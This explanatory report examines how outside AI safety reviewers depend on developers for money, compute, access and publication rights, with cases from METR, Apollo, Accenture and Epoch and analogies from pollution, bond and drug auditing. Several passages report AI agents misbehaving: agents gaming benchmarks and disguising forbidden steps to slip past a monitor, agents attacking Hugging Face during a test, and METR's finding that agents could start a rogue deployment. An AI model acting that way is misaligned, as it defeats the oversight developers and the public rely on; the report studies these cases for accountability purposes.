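# Independence of Outside AI Safety Reviewers Who Rely on Developers' Models, Funding and Compute

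## What outside reviewers do and what independence means

An outside reviewer in AI safety is a person or organization that checks an AI developer's models, safety research or safety claims but is not employed by the developer. Developers here are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These companies test their own models and publish accounts of the results, but much of the underlying evidence is confidential, so readers outside the company cannot confirm it. Outside review is meant to provide that check, but the reviewer nearly always needs the company to supply the model, the computing power to run it or permission to publish the results. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that developers largely control the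 whole process, including what to assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees.

### Who the reviewers are

The best-documented reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donations pay for most of its work. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from them (tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and bill the use of a language model). Apollo Research is a company that tests models for deception and hidden goals. The consultancy Accenture entered the field in 2026 through a partnership with Anthropic, after Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged in September to place outside evaluators inside their organisations. Governments also run institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. University researchers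 test models too, mostly through publicly available products.

These groups overlap a good deal. The AI Security Institute is both a partner and a funder of METR. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for auditing developers, and its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. So some of the people proposing standards for reviewers work for organisations that would have to follow them.

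Legislators are adding one more type of reviewer, the independent verification organization, which a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems against set standards. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organizations earn this designation, but, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, it does not require developers to obtain a review. Illinois will require annual third-party audits of large developers from 2028.

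### From informal pilots to published reviews

Outside review of this kind began recently and modestly. In 2023 METR, then a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tried out evaluations on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some observers took these for audits, but METR rejected that label in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, published by May 2024, and called them informal pilots or research collaborations.

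METR gave three reasons. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed to use the findings in deciding whether to release a model. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI had acknowledged, in the safety document it published with GPT-4, that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems than the versions ARC tested. METR did not list payment as a reason, although the same statement mentions that companies had given it compute credits.

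By 2026 METR was publishing three fairly different sorts of review.

One thing outside reviewers do is test models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the working text a model writes before it acts or answers). METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very robust against countermeasures.

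Outside reviewers also criticize developers' written safety arguments. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) judged that argument inadequate. Anthropic's survey of how people used the model had a small sample and coarse response options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. On this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it. METR published both judgments. A more accommodating reviewer could have truthfully reported only that it agreed with the conclusion.

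The last is investigating incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on their review of about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover.

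### Safety research that AI systems produce

Reviewers now also face AI-generated safety research, which consists of experiments, analyses or papers produced largely by AI systems, usually the developer's own. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme that came out in August, is a good example.

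The automated researchers were Claude Opus 4.8 agents looking for training methods that reduce ten known failures of language models, such as deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into a harmful answer). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, picked a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code. The agent then trained a small open-weight model (one with parameters anyone can download) for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, the agent posted the score where the other four could read it, and the cycle repeated.

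The score measures how much of the distance to perfection a method covers. If the untrained model scores $b$ on a benchmark (a standard test) and the trained model scores $s$, with 1 as the maximum, the method closes a fraction

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

of the gap. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which drops to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement.

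For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also outscored 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures for which the humans submitted ideas. That comparison favors the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points.

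A reviewer would have to check the benchmarks, since they are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The reviewer would also have to check for side effects. Chen and colleagues looked for lost ability in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following, and rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. A method could pass despite causing a modest but real loss in one of these abilities, or a loss of any size in an ability they did not test.

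Cheating needs a separate check. The study's monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents had built training data that imitated the benchmark or had disguised a forbidden step so that the monitor would miss it. But the same model did the research and confirmed the cheating, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating that was caught. In its summary of the work, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it. To estimate how much was missed, a reviewer would have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

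Reviewers need to check a paper's claims as well as its data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the first version of their paper a stronger title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and wrote in it that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. They removed both phrases from the later version. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, and the resulting model came close to the released one on alignment scores (65% of the gap closed, against 72%). Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. Chen and colleagues compare it only with published training pipelines, which used a hundred to a thousand times more data. To test the 15,000-fold figure, an outside reviewer would need to see how Anthropic trains its products.

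The number of methods to review is also a problem. If a person spent one hour on each of the 1,601 methods, the reading alone would take about 40 working weeks. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an automated researcher at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, so a developer can produce methods far more cheaply than a human can review them. The obvious response is for reviewers to use AI too. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had so many transcripts to analyze that it had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", using about $400,000 in free credits.

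Whether this solves the problem depends on the kind of mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that both humans and AI agents miss, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe model. It traces the danger to tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is safer because benchmarks fixed in advance determine success. That seems right, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, and more AI labour does not obviously make that judgment easier.

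### Independence, competence and access

Financial auditors distinguish two senses of independence, and both apply here. Reviewers are independent in fact if their findings are free of outside influence, and independent in appearance if they have no tie that would lead an informed outsider to doubt those findings. A researcher who owns shares in a developer might still write a scrupulous report, while one with no ties might slant a report out of dislike for the industry. Readers cannot observe a reviewer's state of mind but can observe disclosed ties, so rules about independence mostly concern appearance.

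Independence is also different from competence and access, and Brundage and colleagues ask for all three. A law firm with no clients in the AI industry could be independent but not know how to tell whether benchmark answers had leaked into training data. A university group might have both independence and skill but see only the public product. A developer's own safety team has skill and more access than any outsider, but it is not independent. In 2023, ARC knew how to test GPT-4 but did not have the version that OpenAI released.

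The Decoder reports METR's view that incident investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Without a legal mandate, only the developer can grant this access, so a reviewer who seeks more of it will often have to accept more dependence on the developer. A reader who sees a thin review should therefore ask what was missing, because fixing a lack of access does not fix a conflict of interest, or the reverse.

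### Six dependencies

Reviewers depend on developers in six main ways. Each can change a finding without anyone lying, because a reviewer can choose a gentler question, demand stronger proof before raising a concern, soften the wording or leave something out.

| Dependency | What the reviewer may get from the developer | How a finding could change without a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees, grants, contracts | A reviewer who hopes for another contract picks a question on which the developer is likely to do well. |
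| In-kind support | Free tokens, API credits, compute, hardware, office space | A reviewer plans the study around what the free credits cover and never runs the costlier test that might have exposed a problem. |
| Careers | Future jobs, shares | A researcher who may apply to the developer next year wants stronger proof before calling a result alarming. |
| Tools | Models and software for the analysis | A reviewer's AI model overlooks an error of a kind it tends to make itself, so the reviewer has nothing to report. |
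| Access | Models, transcripts, staff time | A reviewer who wants to see the next model drops a minor but unflattering observation about this one. |
| Publication | Permission to print confidential material | A reviewer accepts milder wording to get a report cleared, or gives up on the passage. |

METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report* that needing good working relationships with companies affected how it designed the exercise. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions (the removal of confidential material before publication), and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It stands by its conclusions. Each omission may well have been reasonable, but readers have only METR's word for that. METR deserves some credit for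 mentioning the omissions, since nothing in the published findings would have revealed them.

These dependencies also tend to occur together. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplied the credits, transcripts and premises, and could redact non-public information from the report. METR also said that concern about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgment during drafting and redaction. A reviewer's statement that it accepted no fee therefore addresses only one of the six dependencies.

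## Who pays the reviewers

Developers carry out most of the safety tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. It matches every evaluation in those cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, the developers ran 68% themselves. Others ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card.

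Few outside evaluators appear in the cards, and the same ones recur across developers. Some developers fund evaluators that help test their models. Outside evaluators get most of their money from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, significantly fewer than would be expected by chance. A change in one foundation's priorities could therefore disrupt funding for several reviewers at once.

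The researchers acknowledge that they could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. An undisclosed grant from a developer would make an evaluator look more independent than it is, while undisclosed small donors would make the field look more concentrated than it is. Developers also decide which evaluations to cite, so a review that METR publishes on its own website may not be counted. The count also gives a few days of testing the same weight as a months-long assessment. The 68% is therefore a poor measure of how much outside scrutiny the models received, though it is a reasonable measure of what developers choose to report.

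The reviewers' own funding policies show more of the detail, and they differ a good deal.

### Living on donations

METR has the strictest policy of the reviewers discussed here. It refuses company money and also donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. In *FYI*, an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from these employees as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

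METR's listed supporters now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Security Institute and people at the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. No developer can cut off this funding, though the donors can. METR does not publish each donor's share on its funding page, so readers cannot tell how much losing any one of them would hurt it.

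Donations have grown quickly so far. In its *Updates*, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares that with the $13.6 million METR received in contributions in all of 2024. The comparison is inexact because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Still, a reviewer can evidently raise a large sum without charging developers, at least while AI safety is in the news.

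METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money raised. METR had said in *FYI* that it competed directly with developers for talent and that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Hiring has remained difficult even though fundraising has since gone well, so money was probably only part of the problem.

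AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses concerns about company money but not about investors. A donor with a large holding in Anthropic would raise much the same doubt as an employee, and METR's short public statement of its funding rule mentions only companies and employees.

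Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts API credits (prepaid use of a company's models) from six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Other employees may donate, and Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists "several non-executive employees and alums" of frontier companies among the donors, alongside foundations and individuals. It also says that no donor provides a majority of the funding. This is a useful safeguard because AVERI would probably survive a dispute with any one donor, but it doesn't show how much the employees give in total.

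AVERI's donors also include Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws establishing independent verification organizations. A funder with no connection to a developer can still care a great deal about a reviewer's conclusions, in this case about whether auditing works.

The cost of AVERI's model is hard to judge because AVERI is mostly a think tank. It had a small team at launch, and Brundage wrote that it was not exactly trying to become an auditor itself. It does run pilots, including one in August 2026 that tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions Google could not see. Asked on X whether DeepMind had paid, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work". An organization of this size can run one unpaid pilot, but auditing every large developer annually without payment would be much harder.

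### Selling to developers, or accepting their gifts

In January 2026, Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that market demand for its safety research and evaluations was growing quickly and that it would struggle to meet this demand as a nonprofit. It raised a seed round, an early sale of shares to investors, and set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and some of its research.

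Apollo therefore has to satisfy customers who can leave, investors who can decline to invest more, and foundations that can stop their grants. The announcement gives neither the size of the seed round nor the share of income that comes from developers, so an outsider cannot rank these pressures.

Apollo has a clear conflict of interest, though, because it evaluates frontier developers' models and says that its product team gives priority to "companies at the frontier of AI agent development or usage". The same company could be a sales prospect and the subject of a critical report at the same time. Apollo's main safeguard is to reserve two board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats when Apollo announced this,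 and the second mission seat comes only when the board grows to six. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats in either case, too few to outvote the others. They can object and resign publicly, which may have some influence.

It is too early to say how much Apollo has gained in scale. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other reviewers in November 2026, and that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. METR was funded by donations when it got its agreement, so a reviewer can get one without selling shares or products.

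Epoch AI is funded by both grants and paid contracts. It is a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress and builds tests, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It says on its *Funders* page that it relies primarily on donors, but it also lists work with four developers. It worked with OpenAI to develop FrontierMath and later to audit the benchmark's data. Google DeepMind and xAI had it evaluate models, and Anthropic had it run a small pilot for a new benchmark.

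Epoch says it charges at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidize its partners. Before accepting work, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes and whether the work will be public. These are only two of six considerations it weighs, and it makes exceptions on publication, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it another financial tie to the industry.

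Epoch publishes the amounts of most large donations, and those listed total about $50.1 million between June 2022 and October 2026. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also supports AVERI, gave $47.8 million of this, or about 96%. One grant in October 2026 accounts for $22.7 million. Epoch does not publish the value of its contracts, so readers cannot calculate how much it depends on OpenAI or Google. On the available figures, losing Coefficient Giving would hurt Epoch far more than losing any other donor. Relying on this funder protects Epoch from developers to some extent, but it makes one foundation's views unusually important.

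ARC Prize, a nonprofit, accepts donations from the companies whose models it scores. It runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests that measure reasoning ability rather than safety. Five AI labs gave money toward the third version. ARC Prize said it would spend the money on more and better games for the test, technical infrastructure and getting more researchers to use it. Any of the five labs could decline to give again. ARC Prize has other donors, but its announcement does not state what share of its income comes from the labs.

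In its announcement, ARC Prize says that the labs' gifts have no influence on testing or scoring and that the donors agreed to its standard testing policy. It scores models on hidden tasks, and it recruited a panel of academics, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, to audit the process. These safeguards would make it difficult for a donor to buy a better score, but they offer less protection against influence on the test's design. The labs' money helps build the test, and the choice of tasks affects which models do well, while the panel's stated duties concern how ARC Prize runs and scores its tests. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a donor tried to influence the tasks, but a careful reviewer would extend the panel's duties to cover them.

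### Accenture inside Anthropic

The most direct arrangement is for the developer to hire the reviewer. On September 18, 2026, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and will red-team models (deliberately try to make them misbehave), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic funds this work directly and can presumably withdraw the funding.

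Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. That averages $200 million a year for each company, nearly three times the commitments METR raised in its six-month campaign. These are expected investments, not evaluation fees, so Faculty's earnings from the contract can't be inferred from them. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators, and the company named its first partner six days later.

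Anthropic treats direct payment as temporary. It says that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation and the work is too important and urgent to wait. Until then, it plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports. It is discussing pilots with METR and others, who would bring their own money. The Accenture deal is not exclusive on either side, so another evaluator could in principle contradict Accenture's findings.

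Accenture's existing partnership with Anthropic may be a bigger problem here than evaluation fees. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice within Accenture built around Anthropic's model Claude. It also announced training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Both were meant to help large companies move from AI pilots to full deployment. Accenture therefore has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe, whatever Faculty earns from evaluating it. If Faculty published a damaging finding about Claude, Accenture's clients might postpone the projects Accenture hoped to sell them.

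Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. This makes Accenture less dependent on Claude. But Anthropic has said that Accenture will also evaluate other developers, and Accenture would face the same conflict if it evaluated OpenAI.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that the companies' press releases did not acknowledge or address the potential conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. Anthropic's announcement does mention Accenture's commercial experience, but presents it as a credential, saying that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice and will bring that perspective to the evaluation. This experience may make Accenture a more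 competent evaluator, since people who have watched Claude fail at a client's office may know where to look for problems, but it doesn't show that Accenture is independent.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, their minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator has no "other significant commercial business" with them, and that it accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

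These conditions do not forbid direct payment. Anthropic can pay Faculty and still meet them as written, provided the fee does not depend on what Faculty finds. The business group is much harder to reconcile with them. Whether it complies depends on the meaning of "significant", and a dedicated practice with 30,000 trained staff would seem to qualify. The same condition could become a problem for Apollo if a developer whose models it evaluates became a major buyer of its monitoring tools.

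A reviewer could also meet all of the letter's conditions and still depend heavily on a developer. A lab's donation to ARC Prize is not commercial business, and if it is unconditional, it is not contingent on findings either. METR's free tokens meet the conditions for the same reasons. The signatories called these conditions a minimum, so they may well want more.

### The argument over fees

The case for letting reviewers charge starts with their small number. Brundage and colleagues find only a few specialized private evaluators and government agencies. Most of the relevant expertise is inside the developers. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that provides for independent verification organizations, argues that a paying market would change this by drawing engineers, cybersecurity researchers, auditors and eventually insurers into independent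 verification.

There is some evidence that commercial reviewers can grow quickly and attract investment. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for particular industries, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, and it announced a $40 million funding round in August. But this is only one company in a boom year, and testing how well models do industry-specific tasks is different work from investigating whether they are dangerous.

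From 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 will require annual audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This should bring reviewers more customers, and the demand will recur every year, whereas a foundation can stop funding reviewers and move on to another cause. But the law leaves the hiring to the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes its requirement that the developer "retain a third party".

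Before the Enron scandal, fees from audited companies had paid for a large financial auditing profession but had not produced adequate supervision of it. Supporters of fees for AI reviewers often point to this profession, because companies pay private firms and investors generally trust the result. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud rather than risk losing the client. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors, only after that scandal, and AI reviewers have no equivalent body yet.

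Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor paid by the company it reviews might ask after an unfavorable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" The worry is greater in AI than in accounting, because a financial auditor who loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies, while a reviewer of frontier models has perhaps half a dozen potential clients, all of which can read its earlier reviews. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, expects that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue would have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff".

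Brundage wants demand for audits to grow, but fears that auditors could produce many poor ones to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. A developer that needs a certificate but cares little about its contents will tend to choose the cheapest auditor.

Refusing fees does not remove the developer's bargaining power. Kokotajlo told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and this is true of unpaid evaluators too, because the developer still controls the model. Fees are especially risky because the developer usually chooses the reviewer as well as paying it. Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", along with pooled industry funding. If someone else chose the reviewer, most of the objections above would be much weaker, since the reviewer would no longer risk losing its next job by writing a harsh report. As long as developers choose,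 the case against fees looks stronger for small reviewers with one or two large clients than for those that could survive losing any client.

### Questions to settle before taking money

A reviewer has most leverage before it signs, when it can still walk away. It should have written answers to these questions by then.

1. What triggers each payment? A contract can avoid any mention of findings and still make the last installment due when the developer "accepts" the report, which gives the developer a way to punish an unwelcome one. Fixed dates or completed days of work are safer.

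2. What happens if the developer cancels? Payment in advance or a cancellation fee makes it costly to end a review that is going badly. The reviewer should also keep the right to disclose that a review began and did not finish.

3. How long could the reviewer survive without this client? Suppose it spends $5 million a year and one developer provides $2 million of that. Losing the client opens a gap of about $167,000 a month, which a reserve of $500,000 would cover for three months. To keep all its staff for a year while it looked for other income, it would need the full $2 million in reserve.

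4. What else does the organization sell to the developer, or sell together with it? The answer should cover parent companies and sister businesses, as the Accenture case shows. It should also cover sales that have not happened yet, because a hoped-for contract can matter as much as a signed one.

5. Do the fee and the schedule cover the work? SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release. It received four and reduced the scope of its assessment, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that at least 20 are often necessary. The budget should also include time to rerun a test if the developer disputes the result.

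6. Who approves the report? According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from firms that are new to it. A new firm should find out when that right expires, and whether it can publish an objection if Anthropic withholds approval.

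7. What can the reviewer say about the money? It should be free to publish the amount, the payer, any credits it received and the share of its annual income they represent. A statement that a developer "supported" the work tells readers almost nothing, since the support might be 2% of the budget or 60%.

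## Whether payment changes what reviewers report

People who worry about fees mostly assume that money changes what reviewers report. The best evidence that it can comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there with the state's environmental regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

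### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends the results to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A complete audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

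The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
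- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the engineers checked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. For particulates in smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention, while the engineers found 19% there.

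The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report readings that showed compliance at plants in the new system. Because the same firms behaved differently under different terms, the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

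Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes hardest, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Part of the average difference was due to a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The evidence that reporting became more honest is considerably stronger than the evidence that pollution fell.

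The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because it introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, with too few plants to test each separately. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which hints that payment matters, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that firms the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at their old-system plants, which suggests that checking has some effect of its own.

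Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Even with central payment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor if they were allowed to choose. Auditors could also take the higher fee and report as they did before if nobody checked their readings. Sending an AI developer's money through a fund might likewise achieve little if the developer still picks the reviewer and nobody repeats the tests.

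### Bond ratings

A change at the credit rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Until 1974, S&P charged investors for its bond ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. It then began charging the borrowers that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with those its rival Moody's gave the same bonds. Jiang and colleagues use Moody's as a benchmark because it had switched to charging issuers four years before S&P.

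While S&P charged investors, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging bond issuers instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

This is good evidence that fees moved ratings, but weaker evidence that they made ratings wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before. If S&P was correcting for that, though, it isn't obvious why it would raise ratings only for the bonds with the greatest conflicts. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, noting that higher-rated securities defaulted less often even in the mortgage markets of the 2008 financial crisis. That is a weak test, because an agency could raise every rating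 by one notch and still have them in the right order.

S&P made this switch only once, and other things may have changed around 1974. Duflo and colleagues cite later work by Strobl and Xia that also suggests payment affects ratings. They compared an agency that charges issuers with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

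### Drug trials

Medicine offers many more studies, but they are observational. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, updated 2017) covers 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-sponsored studies reported favorable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). For harms, the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to tell whether company-sponsored studies reported favorable results more or less often.

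Cochrane rates the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Nobody assigned sponsors at random, and a company may prefer to sponsor trials of products it already expects to work, which would raise both ratios even if every researcher were scrupulous. The sponsored group also includes companies' own studies, so the ratios mix self-testing with outside research. Cochrane could have been more cautious about this when it concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favorable findings.

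The review found that standard checks of study quality didn't explain the bias. Company-sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments and were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways the reviewers identified that bias can enter a study, including the framing of the question, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. The conclusions of company-sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often than those of other studies (a ratio of 0.83). Someone judging an AI safety review should therefore compare its summary with its data, and shouldn't treat sound methods as proof that the sponsor had no influence.

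### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented case in AI is FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build. It measures ability rather than safety, but Epoch uses it to score models from both OpenAI and OpenAI's competitors.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to make OpenAI's involvement public. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of December 20, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

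More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many of them did not know of OpenAI's role even after December 20. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied there that Epoch had told some of them that an AI lab was paying, but had not told everyone and had not named the lab. He blamed the contract, which he said barred Epoch from disclosing the funding source. Epoch later stated that the contract never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract allowed Epoch to mention "an AI company" but not OpenAI. In that case, the contract explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI, but Epoch was responsible for not telling some of the mathematicians that an AI company was involved.

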